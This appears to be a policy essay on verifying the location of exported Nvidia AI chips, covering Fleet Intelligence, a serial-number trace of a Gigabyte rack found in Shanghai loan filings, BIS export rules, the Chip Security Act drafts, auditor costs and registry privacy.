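Nvidia has begun to require some customers to use the software. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a broader requirement for some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States, often called neoclouds. They must use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have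 and where those chips are for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Nvidia also said that it would visit customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company gave no timetable and did not specify how audits would verify location.

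Reports also differ on what Nvidia can see. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the software does not provide data directly to Nvidia and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". Tom's Hardware says, more narrowly, that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Yet Nvidia itself describes the data as going to a service it manages. Perhaps Nvidia stores the data but customers control access to their location records and show them to auditors, though this is a guess.

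Even with full access, Nvidia could not find smuggled chips from this data alone. Suppose a neocloud buys 5,000 GPUs, installs the software on the servers holding 4,000 and sends the other 1,000 to China. All 4,000 could pass every check, and the dashboard would show nothing wrong. An auditor would need a separate record of the 5,000 purchased GPUs, such as a registry, to notice that 1,000 were missing.

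Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The trial is substantial, but that number is less than a quarter of Tavenner's shaky estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. It also includes only GPUs whose owners installed the software, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would detect smuggling.

### Can it work, and what would it cost?

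In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act's requirements as new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him privately that of course they could do it, but had never put anything in writing, according to Infobae's account of the interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

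Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody has independently confirmed the conversation. But his account fits with other evidence. Reuters reported in 2025 that independent experts agreed with him that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had acknowledged that sending limited data about a chip's location would be technically feasible. Nvidia has since told some customers that they must use a tool to verify location, which suggests that the company considers the idea workable.

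The association's stronger argument is that the method is untested. The published trials involved a handful of GPUs with cooperative hosts, and no one has publicly tested Fleet Intelligence against people trying to deceive it. A regulator could run such a test fairly cheaply by hiding some GPUs in another country, having experts try to disguise them, and publishing how many the landmarks detected.

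The cost estimates are low. Avellar gives less than $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Transformer gives 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, which works out to the same annual range, but both sources rely on the 2024 IAPS study, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Renting existing cloud servers, as the H100 researchers did, might be cheaper.

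In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways of complying with the bill, including site inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips. CSET concluded that the signals were the cheapest option, according to Infobae, which does not give the figures. A network of servers seems unlikely to cost less than a sworn statement, unless CSET counted the work needed to make the statement reliable.

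Spread over a million chips, the landmarks would cost between $2.50 and $12.50 per chip each year, probably less than an inspector's wages for a single half-hour check. But these estimates leave out the cost of investigating alarms. If one chip in a thousand wrongly failed its check each day, a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. BIS could not investigate that many, so operators and software would have to resolve nearly all of them before an inspector got involved.

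## Tracing diverted hardware back to a buyer

Inspections and timed replies start with a registry entry and are used to locate the chip, while tracing starts with a serial number found somewhere the hardware should not be. Whoever finds the number looks it up in the registry to identify the last company that accepted responsibility for the chip. This works even if the hardware is switched off or in pieces, and nobody needs permission to enter the building where it turned up. A case in Shanghai in November 2026 shows how far a trace can get without a registry.

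### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November, Bloomberg reported that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan from a Shanghai bank, with computing hardware as collateral. The bank's filings with Chinese regulators gave a serial number, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese company. The listed model name matched Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Shipping these chips to China requires an American licence. A standard rack can weigh more than 1,500 kg, and Jensen Huang once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle.

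Bloomberg reported that the rack was at a data centre linked to Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed and is not related to Jensen Huang. The US government had blacklisted Megaspeed earlier that month. Shanghai Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed as part of ordinary commercial cooperation. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

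Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte spokesman Vincent Liu told a press conference that the company had traced the number to a late-2025 shipment to a Malaysian customer, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. He did not name the customer. Gigabyte described the rack as a sample unit and said it had obtained the necessary export permits and a signed promise not to divert the equipment, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

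Liu asked whether the rack itself was in Shanghai, as many headlines said, or only its serial number, and said nobody knew what route it might have taken, according to UDN's *伺服器遭轉賣上海*. Gigabyte has an interest in raising doubts, but the question is fair. Bloomberg's evidence was a document, and the published accounts do not mention anyone seeing the rack. A borrower could have pledged a rack it did not have, using a number copied from a real one. The bank had good reason to check its collateral, so the rack probably is in Shanghai, but only a visit could confirm this. The serial number also identifies the rack rather than its 72 chips, which somebody could have removed.

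| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rack? | Gigabyte | Warranty database and Gigabyte's statement |
| When did Gigabyte ship it? | Late 2025 | Gigabyte's statement |
| Who received it first? | A Malaysian customer whose name Gigabyte knows | Gigabyte's statement |
| Is it in Shanghai? | Probably | Loan filings |
| Where did the chain of custody break? | Unknown | None published |
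| Who moved it to China? | Unknown | None published |
| How many other racks went the same way? | Unknown | None published |

The customer may have sold the rack to a smuggler or to an honest reseller who was later deceived, or the rack may have been stolen. Any of these could have happened at any point in nearly a year. Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies took part, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

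Bloomberg also found records of an $11 million shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025. The recipient was Shanghai Kezhan, another company with hardware at the same data centre. The customs document listed the goods as "storage chassis" but used the product code for computing servers. At $264,108 each, the roughly 42 units were too expensive to be storage chassis. The shipment arrived months before Gigabyte sent the rack to Malaysia, so it can't have included the rack, but it suggests that somebody was already using a similar route.

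With a registry, an official could have looked up the Malaysian customer's name on the day the number surfaced. If the customer had reported selling the rack, the official could have gone straight to the next holder. If not, the customer would still be the recorded holder and would have to explain where the rack went. Regular location checks would also narrow the search. If the rack had replied from Malaysia every day until 14 March, for example, investigators would know which week's freight records to examine. They would still need those records, bank transfers and witnesses to find out who moved the rack.

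### Where identifiers turn up

Buying and selling restricted chips is legal inside China, according to Investor.bg's *Китай се е сдобил с наскоро ограничените за внос в страната чипове*. This helps explain why the chips appear openly in Chinese paperwork. Lenders also want serial numbers so they can identify which racks they can repossess.

| Place | What it may reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
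| Loan filings | Serial number, borrower and lender | They include only hardware used as collateral |
| Public tenders | Model, buyer and seller | The hardware may predate the export rules |
| Resale listings | Model, and perhaps a photograph of the label | The seller may not have the hardware |
| Customs records | Recipient, price and product code | The description may be false |
| Repair requests | Serial number of the broken part | The holder has a reason to avoid the manufacturer |
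| Seized goods | Every label, and a signed reply if the chip still works | Officials have to intercept the shipment |

In 2024, Reuters searched hundreds of Chinese tender documents and found that ten organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. The tenders dated from roughly the three months after the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. Nvidia said the products had been widely available before the change. Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had used old stock, which serial numbers linked to shipping dates would have shown.

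Some documents can't be used to trace chips because they only describe hardware that a company hopes to buy. In 2025, Bloomberg found plans for Chinese data centres with about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, but people familiar with the black market doubted that any smuggling network could supply so many, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025).

According to Ta Nea's *FT* (2025), the Financial Times examined dozens of sales agreements and company documents from the Chinese trade in Nvidia's B200 and found that several of the smuggled systems came from Super Micro, but found no sign that the company knew about the smuggling. An investigator posing as a buyer could ask a reseller for a photograph of the serial number, which a real buyer might reasonably want too.

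Repair requests would be especially useful because the holder has to identify the specific part that broke. But Nvidia says it does not service restricted chips, so a Chinese data centre would probably go to an independent workshop instead. The workshop might later order parts or try to sell a refurbished board, which would give investigators another chance to see the serial number.

Covert trackers can show parts of a shipment's route that a serial number can't. Reuters reported in 2025 that American authorities had hidden them in some shipments already under investigation. In the Shanghai case, a tracker might have shown which warehouse the rack left and when. However, officials have to suspect a shipment before it leaves, and the tracker may be attached to the packaging rather than the hardware. If smugglers repacked the servers, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case, a tracker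 left in the old boxes would stop at the repacking site, which would at least give investigators an address to search.

### Why traces don't give a diversion rate

The number of diverted racks that investigators trace isn't enough to show how many racks smugglers moved, because it includes only those that somebody noticed. Suppose investigators trace 20 in a year. Smugglers moved 40 if somebody notices one diverted rack in every two, but 20,000 if somebody notices one in a thousand.

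Whether hardware can be traced also depends on how the buyer paid for it and what it disclosed. The filings that Bloomberg reviewed include only equipment pledged as collateral for loans, so a company that paid cash would not appear. Shanghai Kezhan declared 32 servers with H200 chips, apparently made by Gigabyte, but left out the serial numbers that would help trace them. After the publicity in November, other borrowers may do the same. The 2024 tender records are also incomplete, because the public databases covered only a fraction of Chinese state purchases, according to Kathimerini's *Η Κίνα απέκτησε πρόσβαση σε προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia*.

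Ranking manufacturers by the number of traces would be equally risky. Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte appear in both the 2024 tenders and the recent Shanghai filings, but that may just be because they sell a lot of servers. Reporters are also more likely to identify hardware whose serial numbers are in a public warranty database, and to search the filings of companies already in the news.

To estimate a diversion rate, a regulator would have to start with the registry, for example by picking 1,000 registered chips at random and asking each holder to prove it still had the chip. If 20 were missing, the rate among registered chips would probably be between 1% and 3%. If the regulator checked 300 chips and found them all, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of registered chips were missing. Neither estimate would cover chips that were never registered.

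Traces are useful for deciding where to look next. Gigabyte believes it made further small shipments to the same Malaysian customer after sending the rack. An investigator who found one of that customer's racks in Shanghai should check all the others, which are much more likely to be missing than racks chosen at random.

### Who answers for a missing chip

A trace is only useful if the company it leads to has to respond. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a last-holder rule that would require the company to produce the chip, show a confirmed transfer to somebody else, or explain the loss. If the company produced a working chip with the right secret key, the serial number found in Shanghai would be a copy. If it had sold the chip without reporting the sale, it would have broken the reporting rule whether or not it knew the chip was going to China, and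 that violation is much easier to prove than a conspiracy to smuggle.

The rule would also stop companies from deflecting questions about diverted hardware to others in the supply chain. Huang told the Senate that companies several sales removed from Nvidia were to blame. Taiwanese server makers told UDN that they could not realistically track racks after selling them and that Nvidia, which approves their customers, was best placed to do so. Both may be right about their own limits, but under the rule an official would start with the company listed in the registry.

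Tracing works least well when the buyer is a shell company. A shell that exists for six months and owns nothing can't pay a fine, and its directors may be people the smugglers hired. Gigabyte says it now uses a system that traces a customer's ownership through three or four layers of shareholders. This could reveal a hidden Chinese parent company, but not necessarily a local person who has agreed to act as the owner.

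A regulator could require new buyers to pay a deposit. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for $300,000 and sells it in China for $450,000, a gain of $150,000. If the authorities discover half of all diversions, and the buyer loses its deposit only when they do, the deposit would have to exceed $300,000 to make smuggling unprofitable on average. If the buyer gets its deposit back only by proving that it still has the server, a deposit slightly above $150,000 would be enough. But this is half the price of the server, and honest start-ups would struggle to pay it.

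Another solution is to hold the seller responsible if its buyer disappears. The seller chose the buyer and usually still exists, and liability would give it a reason to investigate new customers and visit them after delivery. It might also refuse customers it did not know well. Gigabyte says it already turns many away, and a stricter rule could make it difficult for small companies to buy AI chips. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the seller responsible until the chips first reply from their declared facility. The seller would then be liable if a shell company sent the chips straight to China, but not if the shell installed them at the facility first and moved them later.

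Honest victims of theft need a different rule, because a company that had been robbed would have a reason to hide it if every missing chip led to a fine. The company should be able to avoid a penalty by reporting the theft within a few days and giving the police its camera recordings and loading-dock records. A smuggler could pretend to be a victim, but would have to explain how thieves removed a 1,500 kg rack without anyone noticing. A report made before the serial number turns up elsewhere deserves much more weight than one made afterwards. Malaysiakini's *台厂技嘉喊冤“也是受害者”，大马再陷AI芯片转运疑云* reports that Gigabyte says its Malaysian customer may be a victim too, in which case the two companies would investigate together.

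Sellers who took care have the strongest claim to leniency. Liu compared Gigabyte to a food company, which can check its ingredients and processes but can't guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Daniel Gerkin, a lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis, told Reuters in 2024 that the U.S. government would probably struggle to act against a manufacturer that had done enough due diligence.

A signed promise should count for little as evidence, because a smuggler can easily sign a false one. A visit is better evidence, but only if it is complete. Huang testified that Nvidia's team found nothing in Malaysia to support the diversion claims against Megaspeed, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia*, but the team had not been able to check every box. A seller in that position should get credit for stopping shipments, as Nvidia did, but the visit cannot count as proof that the chips were there.

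## Legal duties, access rights and the capacity to enforce them

A company is more likely to account for a missing chip if the law requires it to and somebody can check what it says. American export law still applies to a chip after its first sale, because it covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. According to The National Law Review, a controlled chip stays controlled inside a foreign-made board or server, so a Taiwanese server maker can need the same licences as an American one. But most of the rules govern whether a sale may go ahead, and companies have to tell BIS much less about what happens to the chips later.

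### What companies had to do in December 2026

Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a business with headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The withdrawal of a different rule left some doubt about this, but BIS confirmed the requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026 (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*).

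The November rule on remote access added more duties. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, BIS published it as an interim final rule and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. Companies already have to comply.

| Who | Duty | When |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter or reseller | Get a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless an exception applies | Before the chips move |
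| Exporter or reseller | Obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers | Before the chips move |
| Exporter or reseller without a licence | Warn the recipient that renting too much computing power to Chinese companies later would need BIS's permission | At the sale |
| Seller relying on the exception for American companies | Report the transaction to BIS | By the first business day of the next month |
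| Data-centre operator | Get permission before starting to rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies | Before the change |
| Operator that already rents out more than that | Get a licence to continue | Within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027 |

BIS chose the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add others, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight add that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies. An operator can't avoid the limit on Chinese customers by spreading their work over several connected sites, because BIS adds those sites together. It can't avoid the limit by using a non-Chinese intermediary either, because the rule also covers customers who train models for Chinese companies, according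 to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The monthly reports are the closest thing to registry entries. They name the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, any additional end users, the product, the quantity and the date. The National Law Review's list of required fields does not include serial numbers. BIS could therefore learn that 2,048 GPUs went to an American cloud company's site in Johor in March, but if a GPU surfaced in Shanghai, BIS would have to ask the seller whether it came from that shipment. The seller probably has the serial numbers on its packing lists, so adding them would improve the reports at little expense. The reports also cover only recipients with American headquarters or parents, which are presumably the buyers that worry BIS least. For other buyers in the five countries, BIS has the licence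 application, which describes what the parties plan to do.

BIS requires more from applicants when the chips are going to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, requires an applicant to list remote users in China and several other countries and to describe the recipient's physical security. An independent laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before the shipment leaves the United States. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. BIS intends to check applicants' certifications routinely, by any method it considers appropriate, but nearly all of the required evidence dates from before the chips leave the country.

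Fewer legal duties apply once the chips are abroad. BIS generally requires companies to keep export records for five years, so a seller might lawfully discard the paperwork for a chip that is still running. BIS's reporting rules, *15 CFR Part 743*, do include a section on post-shipment verification reports for high-performance computers. The adjacent section covers thermal imaging cameras, and Grunewald and Fist would extend it to chips, so BIS has more than one precedent for asking about goods after delivery. But BIS often relies on companies to report their own past mistakes. Holland & Knight report that BIS advised companies that had read its 2023 rules too narrowly to submit a "voluntary self disclosure". Congress has considered making some disclosures compulsory.

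### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a broad term that covers visits and signed statements as well as technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding a revised text to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. The Act was still before Congress on 3 December, when The Korea Times reported that lawmakers from both parties wanted to act by the end of the year. If they do not, the bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January and will have to be reintroduced.

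The June text covers chips and computers that the export rules already control, provided that their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and most network-switch chips. A company could satisfy the requirement with any of the following, unless the Commerce Department demanded a particular one:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular attestations that every chip is accounted for, signed by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable
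- location checks using a trusted landmark server
- another method that the Secretary accepts as strong evidence against diversion

An attestation here is a company's signed statement, not the cryptographic exchange with a chip. An American company that signs one must also show that it continuously controls the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud provider could therefore comply without installing any location software. The text doesn't direct the Secretary to require new hardware or anything that might impair a chip, such as a remote kill switch. It also exempts chips inside the United States.

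The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 replacement text, differs from the June amendment on several points that matter for a registry.

| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", such as China |
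| Reporting a chip found elsewhere | Compulsory for licence holders with credible information | Optional: BIS may require a report when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion |
| Record of chips | The Secretary may keep one | The Secretary may keep one |
| Who must supply information for the record | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips |
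| Stronger mechanisms later | The Secretary must require those judged appropriate | The Secretary may require them |

Both texts would allow the Secretary to keep a record of each exported product's location and current user, which would in effect be a registry, but neither would require this record or specify serial numbers. The June amendment would give the Secretary much better sources for it, because a warehouse's security contractor, as well as the exporter, could have to supply information.

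The June amendment, the later text, is weaker on location than the July draft. Suppose somebody moves 500 GPUs from Johor to Bangkok without telling anyone. A location check under the July draft should reveal the move, but a mechanism under the June amendment could work perfectly and not reveal it, because Thailand isn't a destination of concern. A regulator keeping a list of chips by facility would still want to know about the move, since the next one might be to China.

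The two reporting duties would catch different problems. The July 2025 draft would have required a licence holder to act on any credible report, such as a journalist's discovery of a chip's serial number in a Shanghai bank's filings. The June version depends on a failed check, so a report in November might not trigger it if the site's yearly audit were not due until May. But the June version would catch a customer who refused to let the auditors finish, even though the refusal would not prove where the chips are. A good law would make both duties compulsory.

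The June amendment would take effect slowly:

| Time after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The Commerce Department starts assessing possible mechanisms |
| 210 days | It reports to Congress |
| 270 days | It proposes regulations |
| 1 year | It issues the final rule, and exported chips must have a mechanism |
| 2 years | It completes its first review of stronger mechanisms |
| Up to 4 years | It may require the stronger mechanisms identified in that review |

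If the President signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the basic requirement would take effect at the end of 2027 and some stronger mechanisms perhaps not until the end of 2030. Chips already abroad would need a mechanism only when somebody re-exported them or transferred them to a new holder in the same country, and a smuggler would be unlikely to submit them for an audit at that point. The Secretary could also waive any requirement after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if the requirement unduly burdened American competitiveness and met certain other conditions.

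### Why access is the weak point

BIS can demand records from an exporter in California, but it has no right to enter a data centre in Johor. An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm that exported goods are with the approved user at the approved place. Abroad, they need the host government's consent to work in the country and the operator's consent to enter the site. Even if a registry listed the hall, rack and slot of every chip in the building, officials might not be allowed in to check.

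BIS's main response to a refusal is to restrict future exports. Since October 2022, it has treated a host government's sustained failure to cooperate with end-use checks as grounds for putting a company on the Entity List, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) explains. This policy can punish an honest company for its government's decision, though it also gives the company a reason to lobby the government to let inspectors in. The policy works best on companies that want to keep buying American chips and hardly at all on shell companies.

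The November rule gives BIS more influence over governments. When BIS reviews a licence application for one of the five countries, it considers how well that country controls exports and cooperates with American enforcement, so if a government turned inspectors away, its data centres might lose their next delivery. The Commerce Department could also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These threats should influence Malaysia, which wants the data centres, more than China.

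Host governments can also do some of the checking. Malaysia requires a permit to move powerful American AI chips, including those only passing through, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Comparing the two figures would be a simple test. If a site imported 10,000 GPUs but used only enough electricity for 2,000, the other 8,000 might be idle, uninstalled or in another country. Malaysian officials could then investigate using powers that BIS doesn't have there. The most practical arrangement may be a joint inspection in which BIS supplies the serial numbers and Malaysian officials use their legal powers to enter the site.

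Companies that want to check on chips they have sold have only contract rights, which tend to weaken with each resale. Nvidia can require a server maker to accept inspections, but the final operator may have bought from someone Nvidia has never dealt with. If four companies handle the servers in turn, and each has a 90% chance of passing the inspection clause on to its buyer, only about 66% of final buyers would have agreed to inspections. Even when the final buyer has agreed, the clause might be enforceable only by the company that sold it the servers, which may have closed. Going to court would take months, while a smuggler needs only a few days to move the servers.

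BIS could strengthen these rights by granting a licence only if the buyer agreed in advance to inspections by BIS and its appointed auditors, and promised not to transfer the chips to anyone who had not agreed to the same inspections. Sales to Malaysia and the other four countries now need licences, so BIS could attach these conditions to many of the sales most likely to lead to smuggling. The buyer's consent wouldn't override the host country's laws, but a buyer who broke the conditions would have violated the licence, and BIS could act without first proving that any chips had gone to China.

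### Nvidia's inspection of Megaspeed

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he learned of American government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia also looked into its shipments to Megaspeed. Huang testified that computers containing Nvidia's chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them, so unopened boxes were not suspicious in themselves. But he said Nvidia came to believe that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025.

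Huang said he learned of the listing only later and could not recall when. In November 2025, five months after the listing, he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. When senators asked about this, he said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed had diverted any. The listing and the statement can both be consistent with what Nvidia knew, since a blocked inspection justifies stopping sales but does not prove smuggling. But the public statement alone gave little indication that Nvidia had stopped selling to one of its customers.

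According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that several agencies, including his own, had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning it had received about the company in May. The US government had blacklisted Megaspeed by 27 November, when Bloomberg reported on the rack in Shanghai. This was about 17 months after Nvidia's own listing.

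Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has proved that it diverted chips. The Justice Department has sent subpoenas to Nvidia in its investigations into possible smuggling, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. A person familiar with the matter said that Nvidia was cooperating and that investigators did not consider the company a target.

During those 17 months, Nvidia's list stopped Nvidia's own sales, but a distributor with Nvidia servers in its warehouse could have kept supplying Megaspeed without knowing about the refusal. With a duty to report blocked inspections, BIS would have learned of the refusal in the summer of 2025. It could then have marked Megaspeed's chips in a registry as "access refused", required a licence for further deliveries and asked the Malaysian government to open the boxes.

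The law should also make clear who has to make the report. Lawmakers said Huang portrayed Teter as responsible for Nvidia's compliance with export controls, while Teter told them he was not in charge of it, The Korea Times reports. A law could require each large seller to name an officer who must report a refusal within, say, ten days.

### How much BIS could check

BIS enforces controls on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts, so its inspectors can spend only part of their time on AI chips. In the early 2020s, it made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year for all products, and its budget in fiscal year 2024 was about $191 million. These figures are old but give a sense of scale. A thousand visits would be plenty if each meant finding one machine tool in one factory, but checking a data centre with 10,000 GPUs might take a team days.

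The Chip Security Act would add few staff. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that the version the House committee approved would require ten full-time employees for the extra work. They would cost an average of $240,000 each per year and $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031, which Congress would still have to provide. CBO expects them to finish the regulations, process licence applications, find exporters who lack licences and write reports to Congress, but it does not list data centre inspections among their tasks.

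Suppose BIS could free all ten to inspect. If they worked in pairs and each visit took two weeks, including preparation, travel and the report, they could make 115 visits in a year of 46 working weeks. If 500 foreign sites held controlled chips, each would get a visit about once every four years. Pay alone would come to roughly $21,000 a visit. The number of sites and the length of a visit are assumptions, but even with half as many sites and visits half as long, each site would get a visit only about once a year.

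The estimate counts only BIS's staff and leaves out the cost of landmark servers. CBO thinks companies without export licences would already have most of the information the bill would require from them, and that supplying it would cost them less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which CBO must flag a burden on business. The actual cost could be far lower.

More staff would help only if the Commerce Department acted on what they found. According to Katten, BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation. This arrangement and Cantwell's complaint together suggest that other parts of the government doubted the Commerce Department's willingness to act.

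### Who should pay a private auditor

Accredited private auditors could make many more visits than BIS. They could live near the data centres, and an accounting or engineering firm could hire fifty of them faster than a government agency could. The June amendment accepts regular audits as a mechanism, but it does not specify who would conduct them, who would pay or who would be liable for a false report.

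BIS could hold data-centre auditors to the same conditions that its January rule sets for laboratories testing chips going to China. Such a laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, be free from Chinese control and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It also chooses which chips to sample. The auditors, however, would have to do their work abroad.

Who pays an auditor can affect its judgment, even if it is formally independent. If the operator chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to accept excuses for missing chips, because it may lose a customer if it reports them. Having the seller pay is somewhat better, because the seller risks penalties if its customers are smugglers, but the seller also wants to keep selling to those customers.

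The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case is a reason for BIS to assign auditors itself. BIS could also pay them from a common fund. If companies exported a million chips a year, a $10 fee on each would raise $10 million, enough for 200 visits at an assumed $50,000 each. A fee per chip would be fairer to small buyers than a fee per visit, since a $50,000 inspection would cost a site with 10,000 GPUs $5 per GPU and a site with 64 GPUs almost $800 per GPU. BIS would probably need Congress to authorise the fee.

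An auditor who knowingly lies to BIS should face prosecution, but American prosecutors might struggle to bring a case against one who lives in Kuala Lumpur. BIS could require foreign auditors to work through an American firm that would be liable for their reports and post a bond.

Auditors who make honest mistakes should be liable only if they skipped required steps, such as choosing the servers themselves, turning them on and running attestation with the network disconnected. A shipment of 256 servers at $300,000 each is worth about $77 million, and no sensible firm would risk that sum for a $50,000 fee. If auditors had to pay for every diversion they missed, they would refuse the riskiest sites or charge so much for insurance that the scheme became unaffordable. An auditor who took all the required steps and still missed a very good fake would owe nothing, while one who accepted a list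 of serial numbers from the operator would lose its accreditation and its bond.

BIS would have to repeat some audits to find out whether the auditors were following the rules. If it rechecked one in twenty at random, an auditor who signed 20 false reports in a year would have about a 64% chance of having at least one rechecked. At 200 audits a year, BIS would need to make ten repeat visits, which a single team could manage. Each repeat visit should take place within days of the first, so that the operator can't easily claim that missing servers were moved between the two.

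An attestation by the operator would be cheaper still, and the June amendment would allow it for American companies that keep control of their chips. The company would be vouching for its own records, so its statement is weaker evidence than an independent count. But an American cloud provider has assets, executives and future chip orders that the government can reach, so it has far more to lose from a false statement than a shell company does. BIS could reasonably accept these attestations and send most of its auditors elsewhere, as long as it occasionally inspected the companies that signed them.

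## What a registry reveals, and how to limit it

A detailed registry would help inspectors and investigators, but a leaked copy would also help competitors, thieves and hostile governments. The harm would depend on which fields leaked and whose chips they described.

| Who could be harmed | Most sensitive fields | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Facility, status, expected arrival date | How much capacity it has and how fast it plans to expand |
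| Customer | User, if the registry has that field | Which company rents computing power, how much and from whom |
| Government | Facility, rack position | Which buildings an enemy should attack first |
| Owner of a few chips | Holder, address | Where to find a very expensive machine with few guards |

Suppose a cloud company has 11,400 chips in Johor and the registry lists another 8,000 in transit. A rival that saw the entries would learn of the expansion before the company announced it and could try to sign up the same customers first. The repair entries would also let a rival chipmaker calculate how often Nvidia's chips fail, which Nvidia might prefer to keep private.

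Governments worry instead that a registry would reveal which data centres contain AI chips, which satellite pictures can't show. Some of those data centres may do military work.

A start-up may keep an eight-GPU server worth $300,000 in an ordinary office, so its address would be more useful to a burglar than the address of a guarded data centre. The start-up's registry entry would also help a regulator less, because eight chips are far too few to train a leading AI model.

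### Where a chip is and what it computes

A registry has to record where a chip is, but it doesn't need any information about what the chip computes. That information is usually much more sensitive than the chip's location, since it could expose a drug company's research or an AI developer's unreleased model. The two were mixed together in the debate over the Chip Security Act, partly because of the bill's wording.

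The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) required the Commerce Secretary to study "workload verification methods", an undefined term that presumably meant ways to confirm what a chip is being used for. If the Secretary judged a method appropriate, exported chips would have to include it within two years. The Secretary also had to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work.

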